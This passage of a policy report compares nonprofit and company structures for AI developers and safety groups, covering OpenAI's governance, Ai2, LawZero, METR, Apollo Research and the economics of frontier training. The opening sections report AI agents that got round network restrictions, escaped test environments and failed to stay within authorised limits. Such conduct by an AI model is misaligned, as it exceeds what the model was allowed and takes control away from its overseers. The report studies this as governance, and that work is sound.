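- In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own post *Path to Astra* (2026).
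- On 20 September an agent in a training run got round network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, and it paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
- Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

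The Safety and Security Committee had the authority to halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its oversight also covers model development, so it could probably have required changes to training and testing. But a company's managers can pause work themselves for many reasons, including fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, so a pause alone does not show that the nonprofit used its power. Records of the committee's decisions would show whether it did. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require such records, written at the time, for every important safety decision.

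On 16 November 2026 California sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without adequate safeguards, in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and has produced little beyond public material in response to subpoenas. California still has to prove these claims.

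California brought the case under two general laws. Its unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Public nuisance law lets officials stop conduct that endangers the community. Both apply to ordinary companies, so the state could have brought much the same case against a developer with no nonprofit behind it.

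A claim under charity law would probably have required California to show that the Foundation's directors had broken their duties, which is hard because courts usually defer to directors. Under the general laws, the state can focus on what OpenAI did and what it told the public.

The state named the nonprofit Foundation as a defendant, so a court order could reach the body that appoints the PBC's directors and houses the safety committee. Penalties are more awkward because the Foundation would lose money whichever entity paid. If the PBC pays, the cost falls on all its shareholders, including about a quarter on the Foundation. If the Foundation pays, the money comes out of its charitable assets.

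## Ai2, LawZero and METR: nonprofit AI organisations that sell no frontier model

OpenAI took investors' money because it wanted to build and sell the most capable AI models. Ai2, LawZero and METR have remained nonprofits, and none sells a frontier model. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, trains smaller models and publishes their weights, training data and code. LawZero, in Montreal, is looking for a safer way to design AI. METR, in California, tests other developers' models. All three depend mainly on gifts and grants, so Hansmann would call them donative, whereas Battelle and imec mainly sell research.

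| | Ai2 | LawZero | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Main income | Money from its founder's fortune, grants | Donations | Donations |
| What it makes | Open models and scientific tools | Methods for safer AI | Tests of other developers' models |
| What it declines to do | Keep its models secret | Build AI that acts on its own | Take payment from frontier developers |
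| Distance from the frontier | Far behind in size, ahead on a few narrow tests | Early research | Tests frontier models but sells none |

### Ai2's income

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014, a year before OpenAI began. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts his gift to Ai2 at $125 million. Allen died in 2018, and his estate continued to fund it. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that follows Allen's instructions.

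In 2023 Ai2 took in $110.9 million and spent all but about $13,000 of it, according to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax data. Such a close match suggests that one backer was covering whatever the institute spent. ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* lists revenue of $206 million and expenses of $145 million for 2024. Ai2's net assets were then about $82 million, enough for nearly seven months of spending at that year's rate.

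Other funders pay for particular projects. The largest is OMAI, a five-year programme to build open AI models for scientists (Ai2, *Open by design*, 2026). *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports a smaller award for climate research, and the Gates Foundation's *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a grant for education.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
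| Nvidia, the chipmaker | $77 million over five years | OMAI |
| US National Science Foundation | $75 million over five years | OMAI |
| Google | About $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits | Turning a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections |
| Gates Foundation | $1.76 million over two years | A test of AI maths tutors for schools |

OMAI brings in about $30 million a year on average, or a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024. It also makes the federal government a much larger funder of Ai2. According to ProcurementExpress' *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, Ai2 spent $1.86 million of federal awards in 2024, and the National Science Foundation's part of OMAI averages about eight times that.

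Ai2 depends very little on sales. Cause IQ lists some service income from EarthRanger, its wildlife-tracking software. Ai2 also gives money away, including $10 million toward AI for cancer research, which Google Cloud matched (Ai2 newsletter, 2025).

Relying on one family's fortune may subject Ai2 to legal restrictions. Grantable's *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, another compilation of tax data, lists Ai2 as a private foundation in 2024. If that is right, the limits on private foundations' shareholdings apply to Ai2's stakes in any companies it helps to start.

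Ai2's best-known spin-off is Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute*. In 2024, DocuSign paid $165 million for Lexion, a contract-management software company that came out of Ai2's start-up incubator. Ai2 received only its share of such sales. Even if it had owned all of Xnor.ai, the $200 million would have covered less than 17 months of its spending at the 2024 rate. As at SRI, a successful spin-off helps with the budget but can't replace a regular funder.

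### How far Ai2 is from the frontier

Ai2's flagship language model, Olmo 3, came out in November 2025 and has 32 billion weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report, gives about 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. That comes to about 1.38 million chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts the cost at about $2.75 million, or $2 per chip-hour. To make an update, Olmo 3.1, Ai2 ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which added about 8% to the chip-hours.

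This is a respectable amount of computing for an open model. The same guide lists 2.1 million H100 hours for gpt-oss, a 120-billion-weight model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The gap to closed models is far wider. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that OpenAI had spent upward of $100 million on training its latest model, at least 36 times the figure for Olmo. Leading developers seldom publish the size or training compute of their newest models, so outsiders cannot measure the present gap exactly.

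The $2.75 million covers only the training that produced the finished model. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that held for Olmo 3, the whole effort would have used more than five times as much computing, worth about $15 million. Ai2 cites the estimate to argue for openness, saying that when a company keeps its failed experiments to itself, others are left to repeat them. Publishing everything also satisfies the openness rule for scientific charities.

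A small model can still beat much larger ones at a narrow task. In December 2026 Ai2 released Molmo 3, which works with images and comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion weights. ENTER.CO's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reports that the larger version judged distances in three-dimensional scenes within the allowed error 76% of the time, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stayed below 60%. Gemini did better at matching points between images and on some tests of outlining objects. Ai2 ran these comparisons itself, and they cover spatial perception, so they provide little evidence of how the models compare at writing software or doing research.

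Ai2 is still working on large models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents an open system for training models of up to about a trillion weights, which Ai2 is using for the next generation of Olmo. The system supports mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text and so need less computing than their size suggests. Publishing such a system costs far less than training a trillion-weight model with it.

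### Ai2's change of course in 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Bill Hilf, who chairs the board, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Hilf said the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace with technology companies was the best use of philanthropic money. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive.

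Within two weeks, Microsoft had hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, Microsoft also hired Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who co-led the Olmo project; Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo; and Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's chief operating officer.

People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was ending its general yearly grant and would consider proposals instead. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that the fund was still developing its programme strategies. Ai2 had already secured the money for all its 2026 programmes, so the change would affect later years.

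Ai2's general grant, like Fraunhofer's base funding, paid for work that no outside client had chosen. If the fund judges each proposal separately, it will have much more say over what Ai2 studies. Ai2 has no shareholders who could force a change of direction, but a dominant donor can do much the same by deciding what to pay for.

Most of Ai2's announcements between August and November 2026 concerned science, climate, satellite images or robots, which fits the fund's reported preference. The shift began before the change of leadership. In 2025 Ted Schmitt, who directs Ai2's conservation work, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Ai2 could leave some things to companies that had the money for them. He thought nonprofits should fill gaps that companies leave, such as safety, ethics and tools for poorer countries.

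### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, launched LawZero in June 2025. Nolan (2025), in *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors*, reports that he was responding to signs of deception, self-preservation and unintended goals in existing models. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, reports that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million in donations. The donors included Skype founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, the foundations Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI.

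LawZero wants to build what Bengio calls Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. Most developers are instead working on agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions. The World Economic Forum lists scientific discovery and the oversight of agents among the intended uses of Scientist AI.

Suppose a company's agent asks to change the settings of a power station. The Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance that the change will cause a blackout. The company has set a limit of 1%, so its software blocks the change and alerts an engineer. The agent's goal doesn't influence the estimate, because the Scientist AI has no goal that the change would serve.

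The design is not yet proven. A system that checks a very capable agent has to predict the effects of the agent's plans, which may take a model almost as powerful as the agent. LawZero might then need nearly as much computing power as the developers whose race it wants to avoid. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" (Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*), though this is his assessment of his own work.

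Verdict's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero* reports that LawZero chose the nonprofit form to protect its research from market and political pressure. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that Bengio doubts commercial laboratories such as OpenAI will keep to their original missions. He pointed out that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

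By February 2026 LawZero was raising money to grow to more than 200 staff. Canada's government had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" (Hemmadi 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*). Ai2 spent about $450,000 per employee in 2023, including computing and grants. At that rate 200 staff would cost LawZero about $90 million a year, and its first $30 million would last four months.

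Government money would make that growth much easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the aim of avoiding political pressure. Ministers who fund a laboratory may want it to support national industry or stay quiet about a policy. A long-term grant for general work would reduce that risk, as Germany's multi-year agreement with Fraunhofer does.

### METR's policy on payment

METR measures what AI models can do and what risks they pose. Its best-known finding is that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. It also produced a Frontier Risk Report on the danger that AI agents inside a developer might escape the developer's control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the report, according to METR's *Why donate?*.

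Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, writes that METR, which she founded, has not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. It does accept some things from them:

- **Access.** Developers let METR use their models, and have sometimes given it kinds of access that the public doesn't have.
- **Tokens and credits.** Developers charge for use by the token, a short piece of text. METR receives free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Some developers have also provided computing credits.

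Donations pay for the rest. METR states on the donation site Every.org that it cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The only figure for a large gift is $17 million from the Audacious Project, a collaborative of philanthropists, and it comes from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site.

The policy responds to a strong case of Hansmann's contract failure, in which buyers cannot check the quality of what they get. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into computer networks. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, gives the model suitable tools and counts its successes. The model succeeds at 10% of the tasks after two days of work on the tools, and at 40% after two more weeks.

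An evaluator could publish the 10% figure, which would be accurate for the test the evaluator ran. A reader could not tell that more work would have found a greater danger, because repeating the test requires the evaluator's level of access and a lot of skill. The developer might prefer the lower figure, since it would make the model easier to release. If the developer pays the evaluator, a thorough evaluator risks losing the next contract.

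The nonprofit form solves part of this problem, because METR has no owners who could keep the money saved by rushing a test. But a nonprofit that depended on developers' fees would still need to please them. METR removes that pressure by refusing fees, and a company could do the same. Refusing fees also lets METR avoid the tax uncertainty around paid product testing.

Free tokens create less of a conflict of interest than cash would, because METR can spend them only on running the developer's models, not on salaries. The larger weakness is access. A developer decides what an outside evaluator may see, and even an evaluator that refuses its money can lose access by publishing an embarrassing result. The group that became METR tested an early version of GPT-4 and warned that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version and fine-tuning the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*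 repeats this warning, describes the early work with developers as informal pilots, and argues for formal arrangements that guarantee access.

METR's rules on donations also cost it money. Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, expects the next wave of money for AI safety to come from wealth created by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but METR has ruled out gifts from those companies' employees. Yet Barnes wants METR to hire people who might otherwise work for the same companies, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models.

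### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, began in 2023 with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles a project's money. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It had seen growing demand for its research and evaluations and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape that market.

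Apollo set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents as they write code. The venture capital firm 50Y led its seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors. Philanthropy still pays for some of Apollo's research and governance work.

As in OpenAI's recapitalisation, the charity needed a fair price for what it gave up. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its mission, for example on building the field of evaluations. An outside valuation is a reasonable protection, although there are few comparable sales to guide a valuer of such research.

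Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, holds the first of these seats. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote him. On a board of six, the mission directors would have only a third of the votes. They can warn the others and insist on a discussion, but they can't block a decision on their own.

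Apollo Research has continued to work closely with developers and publish the results since becoming a company. In November 2026 it reported on a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, testing and the use of models inside the company. Two months earlier, Apollo had argued that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It wrote that testing only the finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

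Apollo now hopes to sell monitoring tools to companies like those whose models it evaluates. It could lose a customer over a harsh evaluation, and its investors would share that loss. METR has avoided this conflict, but it has to rely on donors.

### Should safety organisations default to the nonprofit form?

Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* argues that people who want to make AI safer too often choose the nonprofit form out of habit. It says founders should ask who benefits from their work and whether any of those people can pay. If some can, charging them helps the organisation grow and shows within days whether the work is useful, while a grant application may take 3 to 12 months. Manifund adds that a company can offer staff shares, and that a small group of grantmakers can't handle a hundredfold increase in money for AI safety.

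Manifund also weighs the tax advantage of charities. A donor who pays income tax at 37% can give $100 of untaxed income to a charity, or keep $63 after tax to spend on a cause in some other way, so the charity receives about 59% more. Manifund thinks that a 10% better chance of growing tenfold is worth more than this. An organisation with a 10% chance of growing tenfold and a 90% chance of staying the same size has an expected size of 1.9 times the original, a gain of 90%. A chance of about 6.5% would match the tax advantage. This assumes that a larger organisation does proportionally more good, which is doubtful for a company that grows by selling what developers like.

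Much of Manifund's case for forming a company is about earning revenue, which a nonprofit can also do, as Manifund does by charging a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. Only two of the advantages it lists, selling shares to investors and giving them to staff, require a company. They matter most to an organisation that needs a lot of money before its first sale, as Apollo's product team may. Luthien, another AI safety group, became a PBC in 2026 because it had joined a start-up programme that accepts only for-profit organisations and was still waiting for the IRS to rule on its tax status.

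The objection about independence is that a safety organisation's customers are often the companies it is supposed to judge. Its revenue then quickly shows what developers want to buy, which may not be what protects everyone else. Manifund accepts this objection for watchdogs and thinks they probably shouldn't take money from AI laboratories. It also accepts that published research and public advocacy fit the nonprofit form better, because the people who benefit don't pay for them.

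Stella Biderman, who leads the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, made a broader version of this argument to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, saying that society needs experts in AI who have no "vested financial interest in its commercial success". EleutherAI turned down a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million, more than 30 times its yearly budget, if it gave up its 501(c)(3) status. Foundations still ask Biderman how they can be sure that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI". EleutherAI's independence has limits, since its funders include two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI.

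Donations create a different kind of dependence. Open Philanthropy, funded largely by a co-founder of Facebook, has supported both LawZero and EleutherAI, so a change in its priorities could weaken several organisations at once. Manifund suggests government contracts as another source of income and cites METR, which provides technical help to the European AI Office. A government deciding whether a model is safe wants an accurate answer more than a developer in a hurry does. But it may also want good news about its own country's companies, so an evaluator would be safer with several government clients than with one.

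## Whether a nonprofit can raise the money and keep the staff

Battelle takes in billions of dollars a year and has no shareholders, so a nonprofit can be large. The table compares the latest known income of the organisations whose finances are relevant to frontier AI, and includes Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent, for comparison.

| Organisation | Latest annual income | Main source | Access to outside capital |
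|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | $13.3 billion (2024) | US government contracts | Some loans; the government supplies the laboratories |
| SRI | About $0.5 billion (early 2010s) | US government contracts | Investors in its spin-off companies |
| Triad, at Los Alamos | About $47 million in fees (2025, estimate) | US government | None needed; the government owns the site |
| Fraunhofer | About €3.6 billion (2025, spending) | Public money, then industry | No bank loans; public grants for large facilities |
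| imec | €1.2 billion (2025) | Chip companies | Public grants and partners' machines |
| Ai2 | $206 million (2024) | Its founder's fortune | Grants and cloud credits |
| LawZero | Nearly $30 million at its launch (2025) | Donations | Possible Canadian government support |
| METR | One reported gift of $17 million | Donations | Free use of developers' models |
| OpenAI | About $35 billion (2026, forecast) | Subscriptions and business customers | Shares in the PBC, loans |
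| Anthropic | $35 billion (year to September 2026) | Business customers | Shares, convertible notes, loans |

OpenAI's figure follows from a forecast in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. Anthropic's figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public.

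Battelle's income is more than a third of OpenAI's, but Battelle spends nearly all of it on work that clients have ordered. A frontier developer needs money it can commit before it has any orders, and Battelle has far less of that than OpenAI. Battelle's net assets were $1.27 billion in 2024, while OpenAI raised commitments of almost a hundred times that in one funding round.

### What the leading developers spend

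OpenAI closed that round on 31 March 2026, with $122 billion in commitments (OpenAI, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia $30 billion each. In the table below, the two earlier rounds come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026), and the latest comes from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

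| Round | Amount | Value of the company | Share sold, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4% |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| November 2026 | $15 billion | $1.25 trillion | 1% |

OpenAI raised just under $50 million in gifts in 2018, its last full year as a pure nonprofit. Funding from investors is also limited. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in the latest round, then cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as doubts grew about spending on AI infrastructure.

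OpenAI keeps raising money because of its plans for computing. In February 2026 it told investors it was targeting around $600 billion for computing, and by July its investor presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Customers are supposed to pay for most of this, but OpenAI still expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in between 2026 and 2030 (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*). The shortfall for 2026 alone is about $45 billion, on CNA's figures, and Ai2's entire income for 2024 would cover less than two days of it.

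A single training run costs far less than these totals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's costs and progress, estimates that xAI spent $490 million and 246 million hours of H100 chip time on training its 2025 model Grok 4. Both figures are about 178 times the estimates for Ai2's Olmo 3. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026. The most expensive run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a much higher forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected runs costing up to ten billion dollars within two years. Developers disclose so little that some recent runs may have cost more than Poleg's chart shows.

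The final training run is also a small part of a developer's computing costs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. At the same ratio, a developer with a $490 million final run would need nearly $5 billion for computing, about as much as the Energy Department requested for all of Los Alamos in 2023. The ratio comes from one company in one year, so it is only a rough guide.

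### How fast an organisation can grow on its own surplus

Suppose a nonprofit has yearly revenue R and keeps a surplus of m for each dollar of it. It then has mR to invest. If it needs k dollars of capital, such as computers and buildings, for each extra dollar of yearly revenue, that investment adds mR/k to its revenue. Dividing by R gives its growth rate:

growth per year = m/k

If an institute keeps 10% of its revenue (m = 0.10) and needs $2 of capital for each extra $1 of annual revenue (k = 2), it grows 5% a year. With revenue of $100 million, it keeps $10 million, which pays for another $5 million of revenue. At that rate, it doubles in size in about 14 years.

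A company can also raise outside equity. If investors put in e dollars for each dollar of revenue, growth becomes (m + e)/k. If the company raises equity equal to its revenue every year, e = 1 and it grows at 1.10/2, or 55% a year, doubling in about 19 months. After five years, it has revenue of nearly $900 million, compared with about $128 million for the nonprofit.

The formula assumes that m and k stay constant and that the nonprofit reinvests its whole surplus. It also shows why Battelle could grow so large. For each dollar of revenue in 2024, Battelle had an operating surplus of only 0.7 cents, but it owned little more than one cent of property and equipment, because the government owns the laboratories. By this crude measure, it could have financed growth of around 60% a year. Government demand for research limits Battelle's growth.

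Frontier developers, by contrast, have no surplus for years. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That makes m about −1.09, so OpenAI needed more than a dollar of outside money for each dollar of revenue before it could add any capital. Its loss that quarter was more than eight times Battelle's net assets.

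Anthropic also lost money at first. Its operating loss in 2025 was $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that it made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, close to $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. A nonprofit could in principle earn the same margin of 8% or 9%, but it would first have to fund years of losses.

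The size of the funding rounds is an unclear guide to how much money a frontier AI developer needs. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion, so it had used only about $9.4 billion net. That sum is about 70 times what donors gave OpenAI, though a government or a very large foundation could afford it. The unspent money was probably useful too, because it gave suppliers reason to believe that Anthropic could pay for the computing it had ordered.

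### Ways round the limit

#### Borrowing

A loan helps only if the new revenue earns more than the interest. In the example, an institute borrows $2 to add $1 of yearly revenue, which yields 10 cents before interest. Mowshowitz puts the return on Anthropic's riskier debt at about 8.5%. At that rate the institute would pay 17 cents in interest and lose 7 cents a year on each extra dollar of revenue. It breaks even when the interest rate equals m/k, here 5%. An institute that grows slowly on its own surplus therefore can't afford to borrow much.

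Lenders finance frontier AI, but they usually want a financially strong company to back the loan. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced a second worth $63 billion. A nonprofit could rent chips in the same way if it found a guarantor.

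Borrowing has played little part in the nonprofit cases, though OpenAI's 2024 funding would have become debt if OpenAI had kept its old structure. Ordinary lenders have no vote, but owing them fixed payments makes it harder for a borrower to turn down income.

Long contracts with suppliers have a similar effect. Anthropic has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of about $269 billion, whether or not it uses their computers. Amodei has said that overestimating growth by a single year could bankrupt the company. A charity's directors would find it hard to justify risking charitable assets this way.

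#### Payment in advance

Customers who pay early supply some of the capital. If customers in the example pay the extra revenue a year ahead, the institute needs $1 of its own capital per extra dollar of revenue instead of $2, and its growth rate doubles to 10%. Haloid did something like this when it paid Battelle for research on xerography, and in return Battelle gave up some control over the invention.

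Few research clients pay early, and in 2025 Fraunhofer had to cover costs from its reserves until clients and funders paid. Many of Anthropic's customers pay based on how much they use its models, so even a leading developer must arrange much of its computing before they pay.

#### Donated or public computing

Donated chips and public grants reduce k directly, since the nonprofit doesn't have to find the capital. Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation are giving Ai2's OMAI programme $152 million over five years, which is less than a third of the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once. The funders have little formal control, but they chose to fund open models for scientists, so Ai2 can't spend the money on something else if its priorities change.

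Governments can provide much more money when they want a particular facility, as with imec's NanoIC line. In exchange, they decide which facilities get built and, through export rules, who may use them.

#### Government contracts

Contracts support Battelle, SRI and Los Alamos, but of all the revenue sources they leave an organisation the least control over its choice of work. This could put a developer that wants to restrict how its models are used in a weak position. In February 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the limits it had placed on military use. Anthropic went to court, where one judge sided with it and another sided with the government in a narrower case. Anthropic could sustain this fight because most of its income came from elsewhere. A laboratory that lived on federal contracts, as Battelle does, would risk nearly all its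 revenue by refusing to lift such limits.

#### Shared programmes

Imec's members share the cost of its research, but their needs largely determine what it studies. An AI laboratory that copied imec would also have to leave the largest training runs to its members.

#### A subsidiary with investors

Nonprofits have raised money on the scale of frontier AI only through a subsidiary. OpenAI's nonprofit first offered investors capped returns. To raise more, it later agreed to give them ordinary shares and take a 26% stake itself. Each new funding round reduces that percentage. If the full $122 billion raised in March 2026 bought new shares at the round's price, the nonprofit's stake fell to roughly 22%, ignoring its warrant. That stake was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion at the recapitalisation. But the nonprofit lost some voting power, because investors could now remove a director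 with about 86% of the other shares instead of 90%.

Investors can also attach conditions. Bloomberg reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone. The Foundation still appoints the PBC's directors, but those directors now have a financial reason to pursue two events that a cautious board might want to postpone. When OpenAI filed its first listing papers, the analyst Nate Elliott said in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) that the company had few other places to find the capital it needed.

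Anthropic's listing is evidence that investors will accept weak votes if they can keep the profits. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026. Buyers got little say because, as Mowshowitz explains, the founders jointly vote a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust elects most of the directors. Investors bought anyway, which supports the view that OpenAI's profit caps put them off more than its nonprofit did. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's founders hold about 10% of the company and gain when its shares rise. A charity's directors may have no such stake, which gives investors more reason to worry about what those directors will do.

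### Pay and the movement of staff

Staff, like computers, are a large cost. A 2024 study by Epoch AI put research staff at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the frontier models it examined, and hardware at 47% to 67%.

Companies pay much of this in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times Ai2's income for all of 2024. Issuing new shares to staff takes no cash from the company, and existing shareholders bear the cost because their percentage falls. Staff can sell once the company lists, or earlier if it arranges a sale, as OpenAI planned to do in June 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) expected Anthropic's listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. The company had about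 5,300 staff at the time.

A charity may match companies' pay, but it has to do so in cash. Suppose a company offers a researcher $500,000 in salary and $1.5 million in shares each year. To match this, the charity would have to pay $2 million, plus $210,000 in federal tax on the part above $1 million. Fifty such researchers would cost it about $110 million a year, more than half of Ai2's income, while the company would spend $25 million in cash. The charity still couldn't offer shares that might rise tenfold.

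A nonprofit can offer staff shares in a subsidiary, as OpenAI did from 2019. That solves the problem of pay, but it gives staff a financial reason to side with the company against the nonprofit's board. OpenAI's staff had such a reason in November 2023.

There is no good count of moves between nonprofit and for-profit AI laboratories, only individual cases. The clearest is the group that left Ai2 for Microsoft in 2026. Pay may have mattered to them, but if Ali Farhadi left to work on the largest models, as Ai2's chairman said, a higher salary would not have kept him. A nonprofit that can't afford the computers needed for such models will lose some of the people who most want to work on them. Ai2 still continued its work, releasing Molmo 3 nine months after the project's leader left.

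Some people, including the staff of EleutherAI and METR, choose a nonprofit anyway, and they may value independence from AI sales. Hwang and Lund's argument that belief in a purpose can replace some pay applies better to these small organisations than it does to a laboratory that needs thousands of engineers.

High pay at companies may eventually help nonprofits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, and the company gives some employees extra votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. People who have grown rich at a developer can also afford to take a lower salary elsewhere. Nonprofits that refuse gifts from developers' employees, as METR does, will benefit least.

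### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The sale gave DeepMind computing power and steady funding that an independent laboratory would have struggled to find. DeepMind later tried to get a more independent structure.

DeepMind's founders negotiated protections before selling the company to Google. According to 9to5Google, which cites a report in the magazine 1843, the two sides signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the sale. The contract was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The board's membership was not public, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

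DeepMind's managers later spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure because they thought a single company should not control powerful AI, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Google ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

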